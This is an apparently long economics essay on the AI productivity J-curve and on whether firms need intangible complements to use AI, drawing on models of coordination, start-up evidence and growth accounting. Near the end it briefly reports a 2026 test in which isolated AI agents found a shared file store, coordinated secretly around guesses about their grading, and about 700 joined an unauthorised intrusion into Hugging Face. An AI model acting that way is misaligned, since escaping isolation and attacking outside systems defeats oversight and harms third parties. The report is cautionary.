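### Can the J-curve explain any result?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson explained rising productivity by saying that the payoff had begun. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argued that October that the productivity data did not yet show the AI boom and would not until companies stopped cutting costs and started building. If a theory can explain both rising productivity and its absence, the national figures do little to support it.

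Under the formula from *The Productivity J-Curve*, the same TFP data can support different conclusions about AI. Suppose that measured TFP grows by 0.8% a year, as it did before AI. A sceptic would conclude that AI has added nothing. A believer could reply that AI is adding 0.8 percentage points but that unrecorded investment is hiding them. If TFP growth then rises to 1.6%, the believer can say that the earlier investment has begun to raise measured output, while the sceptic looks for another cause.

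If unrecorded investment is hiding AI's effect on productivity, economists should be able to find signs of it. To hide 0.8 points of growth, unrecorded investment equal to 4% of output would have to grow 20 percentage points a year faster than the stock it adds to. Investment on that scale would change how many employees spend their time. Training budgets, consultants' revenues and surveys of working time should show some of this. If they did not, flat productivity would be evidence against AI's effect on productivity, not just a sign that the payoff was late.

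National totals can also hide a J-curve. Furman divides companies into a group whose productivity has fallen because they hired people to work out how to use AI, a large group that has barely started, and perhaps 10% that have made substantial gains. If, for example, a tenth of firms gained 10%, a fifth lost 5% and the rest stayed the same, average productivity would not change. This would also fit an international survey that Imas describes, in which over 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity so far.

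To tell the explanations apart, economists need to follow individual firms for several years and record AI use separately from spending on reorganisation.

| National productivity | Explanation | What firm data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | J-curve | Spending on reorganisation rises quickly, and firms that reorganised early later overtake equally heavy AI users that did not |
| Flat | Weak technology | AI users gain little after several years, however much they reorganised |
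| Rising | Payoff from earlier investment | Gains are largest at AI users that reorganised years before |
| Rising | Other causes | Gains are similar at firms that hardly use AI, or began before they adopted it |

The most useful of these tests is whether firms that reorganised earlier improve more than other firms that use AI equally heavily. Neither a weak technology nor a general rise in demand could produce that difference. Economists should also say in advance how long they expect the delay to last, since otherwise they could always extend it.

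Industry data provide a weaker version of the test. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues note that AI use is particularly high in the sector. In May 2026, 31% of its job advertisements mentioned AI or related skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

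This is consistent with a payoff, but the information sector includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Rapidly growing AI sales could raise the sector's productivity even if customers gained nothing from the AI.

Profits should fall while companies increase unrecorded investment. But BLS found that profits per unit of output at American companies outside finance rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A surge in unrecorded investment therefore seems unlikely to have been holding back the whole economy at that time, although the profits of companies that supply the AI boom may hide weakness elsewhere.

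The closest thing to the firm-level test is a study that Imas summarises, in which Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues examined more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. They estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Each additional percentage point that firms spent on training added 5.9 percentage points to the gain, and spending on software and data infrastructure added 2.4.

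Those results support the idea that AI and S work better together, and show that an early loss like the one in American factories is not inevitable. But the firms that expect the most from AI may also choose to train their staff the most.

Even a clear J-curve would not show whether S can cap output. To find out, economists would have to observe firms that greatly increase their use of AI while keeping their procedures and training roughly the same. If S is a bottleneck, each further increase in AI use should add less output than the last, and the gains should shrink fastest at the firms with the least S. Economists could use records like OpenAI's usage data for this test if they could link them to each firm's output and spending on reorganisation.

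## Ways to use AI without building the stock

Firms may need fewer intangible complements (S) for advanced AI than they needed for computers or factory motors. AI workers might fit into a firm's existing organisation, new firms might organise themselves around AI from the start, and vendors might supply some of the complements that firms would otherwise have to build. Each of these would weaken the limit on output, but they change different parts of the model.

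### AI workers in an existing organisation

Some researchers predict that AI systems will become "drop-in remote workers", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Such a worker would use the same software, read the same documents and answer the same messages as the human staff. A firm that already employs people remotely could then use AI without redesigning anything.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that people who blame slow diffusion are making excuses for AI that isn't yet capable enough. If AI systems were really like people on a server, he reasons, firms would find them easier to take on than new employees. They could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and learn from its other AI workers. Hiring people is also risky because good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, whereas copying a tested AI worker avoids that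 risk. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled and enterprising immigrants join a new economy quickly and that sufficiently general AI could do the same.

In the model, this argument raises the amount of S that firms start with. The organisation capital that supports human work, O, would also support AI work. As an illustration,

complements available to AI = S + θ · O

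where θ is the share of the old organisation that AI workers can use. Suppose S is 1, O is 10 and the elasticity between AI labour and complements is 0.5.

| Share of O that AI can use (θ) | Usable AI services when AI labour = 10 | Usable AI services when AI labour = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 19.8 | 22 |

If AI workers can use the whole organisation, the firm can absorb ten times as much AI labour with no loss. With a hundred times as much, it wastes about four fifths of that labour. Firms hire people constantly, as Patel says, but they rarely multiply their workforce by a hundred, and their managers and meetings are set up for their current number of staff. Drop-in workers would therefore delay the shortage of S, perhaps by years, but it could still happen.

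Patel also raises the main objection, which is that most jobs need skills and background specific to one company. In December 2025 he saw no reliable way for AI systems to pick these up. He describes a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this would be easy to train for. But a laboratory would be unlikely to build a training programme for its own way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person can learn both from a few corrections. Patel expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, so his argument for fast adoption applies to AI that he thought was still years away.

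Even an AI worker that learned as well as a person would need authority to act. At the invented insurer, a flawless AI claims handler would still have to wait for a supervisor to sign each payment. The insurer could abolish this rule quickly, but it would first want to know how often the agents make mistakes and who would answer for them. With a new employee, it settles such questions through probation, references and the threat of dismissal. It would have to work out an equivalent for AI, which is organisational redesign and therefore part of S. θ therefore depends on a firm's rules, and sometimes on the law, as well as on how capable the AI is.

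### New firms and the threshold in coordination

A new firm has no old routines to lose, which may help explain why younger factories did better with AI. In the model, its loss of old organisation capital, κ · W, is zero. The firm still needs some S, because somebody has to decide what the agents may do and who checks their work. A modeller would have to treat this initial stock as a cost of founding the firm, since the adjustment-cost formula borrowed from *GATE* makes it impossible to build S from nothing.

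Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model what might happen when such firms compete with human ones. They distinguish an agent's competence, meaning its skill at particular tasks, from its coordination, meaning how well it works with others. In their main numerical example, a firm with m workers produces

output per worker = competence · e^(1.75·m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(q − 1)

where q is the workers' average coordination. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. The last term represents the effort of keeping up with more colleagues. When q is below one, this effort eventually outweighs the gains, and output per worker peaks at

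m = 1.75 / (1 − q) − 1

| Coordination (q) | Most productive firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Better coordination changes the best size, very sharply as q approaches one. More competent workers produce more at every size but leave the best size the same.

The human workers in the example specialize in either coding or writing, and the product needs both. Each worker scores 9 in their own skill and 1 in the other. A balanced team averages 5 in each skill and produces 13.8 units per person, compared with 5.0 for a team of only coders. Imas and colleagues use this to show that a group of people can outperform AI that is better than any of them working alone.

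The model then adds AI agents that score 4 at both tasks and coordinate increasingly well. In this version, a copy of the AI costs as much to run as a person could earn elsewhere. When q reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms of about eleven copies match the output per worker of the human teams, although the agents are still less skilled than a balanced team. Just beyond that point, all twelve specialists lose their jobs. The change is abrupt because people and AI work in separate firms, and one kind of firm undercuts the other. In another example, where people and AI work together in one firm, the number of specialists falls gradually as the AI becomes more competent.

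A second abrupt change comes when q passes one. An AI firm then produces more per agent as it grows, and in a very large market one firm ends up producing almost all the output. Small markets can still support human firms, because no firm can grow beyond what its customers will buy.

A modeller could use *Organizing Intelligence* to argue that new firms do not need S, because coordination is a property of the agents and is the same in every firm from its first day. But the model assumes this, so it is not evidence for it. The model also does not represent the passage of time. It compares economies with slightly different AI, and an outsider can replace a whole industry at once if nobody ends up worse off. The jump at 0.85 means that a small improvement in AI can have large consequences, but the model does not show whether they would take a month or twenty years.

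S could matter even in an economy of this kind. While q is below one, AI production expands through many small firms rather than a few large ones. If each firm had to set up its own records, procedures and checks, S would have to grow as fast as the number of firms.

AI teams seem to be below the threshold so far. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord in which a team's output is proportional to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by 39% to 60%. They warn that these estimates understate the value of large teams, which also finish sooner. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest came from what a single agent could do over a long task. Coordination may matter less for work like the insurer's, because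 most claims are unrelated.

### AI that reduces the cost of coordination

Established firms could also use AI to manage work. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, calls such systems agent capital. A team of n equally skilled workers provides

effective labour = n / (1 + c · n)

where c is the cost of coordinating each additional worker. With the values in Farach's newsroom example,

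c = 0.3 / (1 + agent capital)

Without agent capital, ten reporters provide only 2.5 reporters' worth of effective labour, and a team of any size would provide at most 3.3. With five units of agent capital, c falls to 0.05, so the same ten reporters provide 6.7 and the maximum rises to 20. Farach also treats 1/c as the number of people one manager can supervise. A hierarchy of 400 workers would need about 171 managers without agent capital and 21 with five units.

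Farach notes that a person directing AI agents faces the same difficulty, because each agent needs instructions and monitoring. If n is the number of agents, the formula has the same form as the earlier worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, with 1/c in place of S. Usable AI services are still limited, but the firm raises the limit by buying more AI. If agent capital grew as fast as AI labour, firms would never run short of this kind of S.

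This depends on c falling towards zero. Farach acknowledges that people may always have to spend some time verifying and auditing what the agents do, which would put a floor under c. If that floor were 0.05, the maximum would stay at 20 however much agent capital the firm bought. The insurer has such a floor because its supervisors can read only 60 files a day.

The benefit may also depend on the manager. Farach includes a parameter for how far agent capital favours skilled managers. With five units of agent capital, a manager with a tenth of the best manager's skill can lead a team of up to about 14, rather than 3.3, if the technology helps nearly everyone, but the maximum hardly rises if it mainly helps the best managers. In the second case, firms with weak management, which probably have little S to begin with, would gain the least. Farach simulates a single organisation without competitors,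 so the model does not show whether better-managed firms would drive the others out.

### What slows new firms down

Evidence on firms built around AI comes mostly from start-ups. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compare AI-based start-ups with other American start-ups of the same industry and age. The AI-based firms have 25% fewer staff, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers are each about 15% lower. Their valuations are similar, which suggests that investors think firms designed around AI can manage with less organisation, though investors may be too hopeful.

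These firms also have to become a large part of the economy to affect national output. Suppose they produce 1% of output today and their output grows 50% a year relative to everyone else's. They would reach half of the economy in about 11 years, or in a little under seven if their relative output doubled every year. A simulation could therefore show a long delay even if every new firm had all the S it needed.

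Several things could keep that growth slow. Imas and colleagues list regulation, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts among the reasons one giant AI firm would probably not take over in practice. A new insurer, for example, needs a licence, enough reserves to pay claims, and customers willing to leave a company they already trust. A new hospital or airline also needs buildings or aircraft. Good AI agents can help with the paperwork and marketing, but they don't remove any of these requirements. A software company faces fewer of them, so its industry may change much earlier.

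UNC Kenan-Flagler describes a study of nearly 95,000 American start-ups, which found that generative AI lets them raise money and reach important milestones with fewer workers. However, Walker (2026) observes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that AI-based start-ups spend as much as before or more, because the cost of running AI models replaces wages.

AI-based start-ups also depend on unusual people. According to Fortune (2026), their staff are more likely to have advanced degrees and to come from prestigious employers, and the firms cluster in Silicon Valley. If only such people know how to organise a company around AI, the number of new firms will depend on how many of them there are, just as the growth of S in older firms depends on the people who can redesign the work.

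### Renting AI instead of buying it

Most established firms pay for AI by subscription. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, about AI's effects on their companies. The survey received 748 responses between November 2025 and January 2026, and the latest version of the paper uses 734. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026.

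The executives estimated how much AI had changed their revenue, employment and other results. This avoids having to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects a company, but it relies on the executives' judgement. Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity growth by subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue. By this measure, AI raised revenue per worker by 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' forecasts implied a further 1.8% in 2026. When asked directly about output per worker, the executives gave higher figures of 1.8% for 2025 and 3.0% for 2026.

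Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay between better work and higher revenue, along with quality improvements that revenue does not yet show. They connect it to the productivity J-curve. The direct estimates for 2025 are close to the revenue-based forecasts for 2026, which fits a delay of about a year. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, who may be too optimistic about how much AI helps.

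Baslandze and colleagues used growth accounting to estimate that only about 15% of the gain in revenue per worker came from additional capital, or roughly 0.3 of the 1.8 percentage points for 2026. In the computer boom of the 1990s, capital and TFP contributed about equally. Among firms that answered a question about the type of spending, small ones planned to put 64% of their AI budgets into subscriptions, services and training, and large ones 55%. Baslandze and colleagues conclude that firms adopting AI mostly rent intangible capital, while technology companies make the large investments in data centres and cloud infrastructure.

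The survey shows that firms can get AI labour (X) without owning much capital, but not that they can use it without reorganising. A firm with a subscription mainly rents the AI model, which is intangible capital for the company that built it. In the growth model, the subscription buys X. The insurer also rents its agents, and it is still short of S.

The measure of capital cannot settle the matter either, because it uses the book value of buildings, equipment and intangible assets, and accounting rules keep most training and reorganisation off the books. A firm that spent heavily on S would show almost as little growth in capital as a firm that spent nothing. Baslandze and colleagues got similar results when they counted part of AI spending as capital, but that adjustment would still leave out most of the time employees spend changing how they work.

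Other answers in the survey suggest that S still matters. Revenue per worker rose most at firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers. Firms that emphasised training or better management showed no clear gain. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that using AI for training and management requires deeper organisational changes and takes longer to produce gains. Early adopters may therefore have started with the uses that need the least S, and their experience would then make AI look easier to adopt than it will be for the rest of the firm's work.

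The survey also gives some support to Patel's claim that AI's missing capabilities explain slow adoption. Among firms that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, 42% considered the technology immature and 33% were unsure what it could do. But 36% said their workforce was not trained to use it, 36% had privacy concerns and 11% lacked data. Executives could give several reasons, so both kinds of obstacle may apply to the same firm.

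### Whether a vendor can hold the stock

A vendor can supply some of the stock S along with the AI, for example by selling a complete claims service with tested procedures and connections to common record systems. Kim and Koning find that building AI into a product is one of the main ways start-ups expand knowledge work without large teams. Many new AI-based firms may therefore affect the economy as suppliers to older firms rather than as rivals.

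HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* quotes the argument that firms that import capabilities from AI models may no longer be "constrained by human attention". This is plausible for the parts of S that are the same in every firm, because a vendor can build them once, sell them many times and update them when a new generation of AI arrives. Renting helps much less with the parts that differ between firms.

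Suppose 100 insurers each need $33.6 million of S, the amount that $10 million a year would build in five years. If each builds its own, they need $3.36 billion in total. If 60% of S is the same at every insurer and a vendor builds that part once, the total falls to about $1.36 billion. Almost all of that is for the 40% that each insurer must still build itself, such as correcting its own records and deciding who may approve a payment. An insurer that kept spending $10 million a year could finish its part during the second year instead of the fifth, although it would also have to pay the vendor.

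Renting therefore reduces the total cost of S and the time each firm must wait, but a vendor still has to build the shared part. A simulation of the whole economy should include the vendor's stock, with its own investment and depreciation. It should also limit how far the shared part can substitute for the firm-specific part, since a better claims package would not give the insurer's supervisors more working hours.

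The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns that a firm that commits to one AI vendor too early may, within six months or a year, be stuck with a platform that no longer suits it. If the insurer then changed vendors, it could lose the procedures and training it had built around the old one. In the model, this would raise depreciation on the insurer's own part of S, even though the vendor maintained the rest.

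## What happens in the model if AI builds the stock

In the model so far, people build the stock of intangible complements (S), and this stock limits how much AI labour (X) can add to output. Chatterji and colleagues note that new kinds of intangible capital usually take many years to accumulate, but that the process would speed up if AI agents could "build their own intangible knowledge capital for coordination". They do not model this or estimate how much time it would save. The equations and numerical examples that follow are illustrations unless they come from a named source.

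### What the agents would have to learn

Chatterji and colleagues describe production as a network of steps, where speeding up one step helps only as far as later steps can handle the extra work. They therefore expect larger gains near the end of the process, where fewer bottlenecks follow. The insurer would gain more from an agent that writes to customers after approval than from one that sends the supervisors more files. To gain much more, it needs new paths through the network, and those paths are part of S.

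Building a new path often requires tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words. Chatterji and colleagues retell how the Japanese company Matsushita tried to make a home bread machine in 1985. The dough baked unevenly, and the engineers couldn't tell from X-rays of hand-kneaded and machine-kneaded loaves what to change. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months watching a hotel's head baker and practising his way of stretching and twisting the dough. She and the engineers took another year to build the movement into the machine.

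An AI system's tacit knowledge is much easier to pass on because it is stored in the model's numerical weights, which a company can copy to another machine. If one of the insurer's AI agents learned to settle storm claims, the others could have the same skill almost at once. But somebody would first have to find out what the experienced handlers do, and that might take as long as it took Tanaka. AI could therefore make some parts of building S very fast and leave others nearly as slow as before.

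### Three assumptions about people and AI

Let H be the time that people spend on redesign, which stays fixed, and suppose that firms always assign the same share of their AI labour to building S. Intangible investment is then

J = J₀ · (0.7 · H^r + 0.3 · X^r)^(1/r)

where r sets the elasticity of substitution between people and AI in building S. This is separate from the elasticity between S and AI labour in production. H, X and S all start at 1. S loses a fifth of its value each year and J₀ is 0.2, so S stays constant until AI labour starts to grow.

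AI labour grows tenfold a year in the example, which is extreme by ordinary economic standards but not by those of recent AI progress. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) also reports that the number of human-equivalent researchers the world's AI chips could support has doubled about every ten months for six years. That figure assumes software as efficient as the brain and counts only hardware growth.

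| Year | AI labour | S if the elasticity in building is 0.5 | S if it is 1 | S if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.20 | 2.99 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1.28 | 10.8 | 1,993 |
| Eventual growth | Tenfold a year | None | Twofold a year | Tenfold a year |

At an elasticity of 0.5, human labour limits investment. However much AI labour firms have, J cannot exceed 1.43 (1/0.7) times its starting level, and S levels off at the same multiple. As in production, an elasticity only slightly below one is much less restrictive. At 0.9, S could grow about 25-fold before levelling off.

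With an elasticity of one, the formula becomes J = J₀ · H^0.7 · X^0.3. There is no ceiling, but the continuous growth rate of S eventually settles at 0.3 times that of AI labour. If AI labour rises tenfold each year, S ends up roughly doubling each year, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

When AI can easily replace people in building the stock, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, people's contribution eventually becomes negligible and S grows as fast as AI labour. But S stays at about 1/500 of the level of AI labour, a level that AI labour had reached 2.7 years earlier.

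Firms could also assign a larger share of their AI labour to building S. Raising the share from 5% to nearly 100% would put nearly 20 times as much AI labour into building S. At an elasticity of one, this would multiply J by about 2.5. Firms could do this only once, so it would not change the long-run growth rate of S.

### Which combinations hold output back

The growth of usable AI services (E) also depends on how well AI labour can make up for missing S in production. The table combines the two elasticities, using the earlier formula for E with equal weights on X and S.

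| Elasticity between people and AI in building S | Production elasticity between X and S: 0.5 | Production elasticity: 1 | Production elasticity: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lasting bottleneck: E stops growing | Slower growth: E grows at 0.5 times the rate of X | Little effect: E is about 7 months behind X |
| 1 | Lasting bottleneck: E grows at 0.3 times the rate of X | Slower growth: E grows at 0.65 times the rate of X | Little effect: E is about 7 months behind X |
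| 2 | Delay: E is 2.4 years behind X | Delay: E is 1.4 years behind X | Little effect: E is about 7 months behind X |

S is therefore a lasting bottleneck only if firms find it hard both to replace S with more AI labour and to replace people with AI in building S. If AI can easily build S, even a firm that badly needs it faces only a delay. Who builds S hardly matters if more AI labour can easily make up for a lack of it.

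The delays would be longer if AI labour grew more slowly, because firms would take longer to close the same proportional gap. If AI labour only doubled each year, the 2.4-year delay would eventually become about 5 years, and the 7-month delay would become 2 years.

### How the human ceiling could rise

People may be hard to replace in building S because somebody has to check the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models human steering and verification as the scarce complement to AI labour, and counts only the "verifiable share" of agents' work. If the insurer's agents drafted a thousand new procedures, the insurer could safely adopt only as many as it could check.

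The ceiling need not stay where it is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies AI research, where a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of computing hardware share complementary tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and computing power is unlimited, research can reach at most

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of researchers and σ is the elasticity between tasks. As AI takes over more tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times its original level when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

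If the same formula applied to building S, AI that could do more of the work would raise the ceiling, but running more copies of the same AI would not. If the share of the work that only people can do fell by a fifth every year, the ceiling would rise by about 77% a year, and S would keep growing instead of levelling off. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that growth accelerates only once AI takes over the vast majority of the "weak links" in production, which delays the large gains.

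Tadepalli estimates that AI research is more likely to be limited by the amount of work AI can do with fixed hardware than by the share of tasks it can do. The amount of work was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. This may not hold for building S, because a firm that can rent more agents still cannot easily rent authority over its own staff. The estimate of the share of tasks is also based on software and research tasks, which usually have clearer success criteria than a reorganisation.

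Economists would need three measurements to make the same estimate for S: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit the overall result. Benjamin Jones identifies these measurements for research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

### When output pays for more AI

A shortage of S also weakens the feedback loop in which higher output pays for more AI labour. Suppose AI can do every task, firms spend a constant share of output on it, and physical capital grows in line with output. Each dollar buys more AI labour every year, at a growth rate p. If usable services grow at k times the rate of AI labour, with k taken from the table of combinations, output grows at

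g = p · k / (1 − k)

This follows because AI labour grows at p + g, as firms have more dollars to spend and each dollar buys more of it. Output grows at k times that rate.

If p is 10%, output grows by 4.3% a year when k is 0.3, by 10% when k is 0.5 and by 18.6% when k is 0.65. This p is far below the recent pace, which cannot continue forever. When k is zero, extra AI labour adds nothing and the loop stops. When k is one, growth never settles at a steady rate. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this kind of acceleration with robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

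The feedback amplifies the effect of the elasticity in building S on output growth. With a production elasticity of one, raising the building elasticity from 0.5 to 1 increases k only from 0.5 to 0.65 but nearly doubles output growth.

A scarce input can slow explosive growth but still leave it very fast. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, land is in fixed supply, has an elasticity of substitution of one with other inputs, and receives 5% of output. Full automation would then raise the long-run growth rate from about 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times that rate.

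The loop could also bypass the firms that are short of S. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, while consumer goods still need human labour. Machines then multiply quickly, but consumer output may hardly rise. Similarly, AI developers and chipmakers might reorganise long before insurers or hospitals do. AI labour would then keep growing rapidly for as long as investors expected customers to catch up, even though most firms could not yet use it.

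### An estimate from growth accounting

Bontadini and colleagues estimate how much productivity could rise if AI made intangibles cheaper to produce. They divide the economy into an upstream sector that creates intangibles, such as software, designs and business processes, and a downstream sector that uses them to make goods and services. The upstream sector includes people who create intangibles inside ordinary firms, so the insurer's redesign team would belong to it.

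AI then raises productivity in two ways. Through the production effect, the upstream sector makes more from the same inputs, which raises national productivity in proportion to the sector's size. Through the use effect, cheaper intangibles lead firms to use more of them per worker. In the long run, the two add up to

extra growth in labour productivity = (ω · a) + (s / l) · a

where a is the number of percentage points by which TFP growth upstream exceeds TFP growth elsewhere. The upstream sector's share of output is ω, the share of income that goes to intangibles is s, and labour's share is l. Bontadini and colleagues set ω equal to s, and l at 60%.

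| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream share of output | 15% | 10% |
| Upstream advantage in TFP growth | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| Production effect | 0.38 points a year | 0.10 points a year |
| Use effect | 0.63 points a year | 0.17 points a year |
| Total | 1.0 point a year | about 0.3 points a year |

These are their central estimates, and they describe the American figure as a boost of "as much as" one point. They consider a full range from 0.07 to 2 points. They add that the model does not show how long the economy would take to reach this rate.

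The American advantage of 2.5 points comes largely from software. Between 2012–2017 and 2017–2024, the gap in TFP growth between the software industries and American business as a whole widened from 2.1 to 4.7 points. Bontadini and colleagues attribute this 2.6-point increase to generative AI. That is generous, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022 and software could have improved for other reasons. They find some support in the price of all intangibles, which fell by about 2.5% a year relative to other business output from 2019 to 2022. But almost all of that period also came before ChatGPT, and cheaper software does not necessarily make it cheaper to redesign an approval procedure.

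Bontadini and colleagues' method has no human ceiling, because growth accounting cannot show what happens when an input becomes very scarce. They also expect a smaller productivity J-curve than with earlier technologies, because firms can get AI through software and internet connections they already have. This makes AI easier to install, but the insurer had no trouble installing its agents.

An advantage of 2.5 points would also do little to reduce the cost of rapidly building S. In the earlier example, where GDP grows by 3% a year and S by 30%, the necessary investment reached 103% of GDP after ten years. With the 2.5-point advantage, it would still reach about 80%. To hold it at the original 10%, productivity in building S would have to grow by about 26% a year relative to productivity in the rest of the economy, ten times the advantage that Bontadini and colleagues assume. AI might achieve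 this in writing software. If it did so for every part of S, their estimates would be much too low.

### Work that takes time however many agents do it

Some of the time needed to build S is waiting time, which AI can't shorten. Suppose a redesign at the insurer takes 24 months. AI can speed up 15 months of that work, but the insurer needs the other nine to test the new procedure through a winter of storm claims. AI that works ten times as fast would shorten the whole project to 10.5 months, and even with infinitely fast AI it would take nine.

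If the insurer can run many such projects side by side, waiting adds to the delay but does not change how fast S eventually grows. Waiting has a more serious effect when each round depends on the results of the last. If a nine-month round can at most double S, S can grow at most 2.5-fold a year, however fast AI labour grows. With AI labour growing tenfold a year and a production elasticity of 0.5, the 2.4-year delay would become a lasting bottleneck.

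Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes a similar argument about research. No matter how many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell argues that most growth models leave out this limit and allow arbitrarily fast progress if there are enough researchers.

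In Trammell's model, whichever is scarcer limits research: the researchers and equipment, or "parallelization technology", which means the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves:

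- If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, it does not slow progress.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A modeller could add the same limit to S by making J depend on the smaller of AI labour and the amount of AI labour that firms can coordinate. If the amount they could coordinate grew threefold a year, S could eventually grow at most threefold a year, even if AI could do all the work.

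The limit is probably weaker for S than for research. A second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing, whereas two insurers that each merge their own records both end up with something useful. Thousands of firms can therefore reorganise at the same time, and the difficulty of dividing up the work applies mainly inside each firm. It applies more strongly to the shared procedures that vendors develop, because a second vendor developing the same package adds little.

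Trammell also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can start with identical knowledge and exchange code and records of experiments without years of training. This could bring a large but limited one-time gain. AI researchers also tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

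Evidence on teams of agents shows why a firm might hesitate to let them organise themselves. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning tasks by 39% to 70%. Newer agents may do better. But they also describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a shared file store, turned it into a message board and posted 70,000 messages, many based on false ideas about how the testers would grade the agents. About 700 agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

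Those agents built a way of coordinating, apparently without human help, but for a purpose nobody had approved. A firm would count such a system as part of S only if it helped with the firm's own work. So agents might build coordination systems quickly while people still took time to decide whether to use them.

Trammell stresses that researchers have barely studied how strong these limits are, so they might not delay rapid progress at all. To measure them, he proposes giving increasingly large teams of agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, then seeing when extra agents stop helping. A similar experiment could measure the limit for S. Companies could give teams of different sizes copies of the same messy insurance records and time how long each team takes to produce a database the claims department can use.

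## Evidence on which parts of the stock AI can build

Nobody seems to have published that experiment, so the evidence on whether AI can build intangible complements (S) comes from studies with other aims. Babina and colleagues come closest to answering the question directly, because they trace the productivity gains from AI to the organisation capital that firms built with it. In their data, however, people built that capital.

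### People with AI skills

Babina and colleagues measure a firm's investment in AI by the share of its workforce with AI skills, from older machine learning to generative AI and agents. Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that firms where this share grew one standard deviation faster had 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth between 2018 and 2024, and 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Each difference is roughly one point a year. Babina and colleagues found no such link over the previous decade.

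Acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and pandemic shocks do not explain the result. But it is still a correlation. For example, a capable new chief executive might both hire AI specialists and improve the company in other ways.

To find out where the productivity gains came from, Babina and colleagues used workers' job descriptions to identify the jobs that build organisation capital. Among AI-skilled jobs, 58% did so, compared with 31% of other jobs. The share among AI-skilled jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs hardly changed. The gains came from the AI-skilled jobs that build organisation capital. At the insurer, this group would probably include a data scientist who turned the best handlers' judgement into a tool for everyone, but not one who only prepared a weekly forecast.

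Babina, in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, also finds that the gains build up over several years and are especially strong at firms that began with little organisation capital. Both findings are consistent with a stock that accumulates slowly and is most valuable where it is scarce, although firms with little organisation capital may also have had easier improvements left to make.

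This evidence is about people with AI skills, and it doesn't show that AI systems could build S alone. Most of the period from 2018 to 2024 was before ChatGPT, and job descriptions don't show whether an engineer wrote a system by hand or had a model write it. If AI were taking over the work of building S, the organisation capital added per AI-skilled employee should rise every year, which economists could check.

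Most of the people who build organisation capital probably have no AI skills. If 2% of a firm's jobs were AI-skilled, the percentages above would mean that those jobs made up only about 4% of the jobs that build organisation capital.

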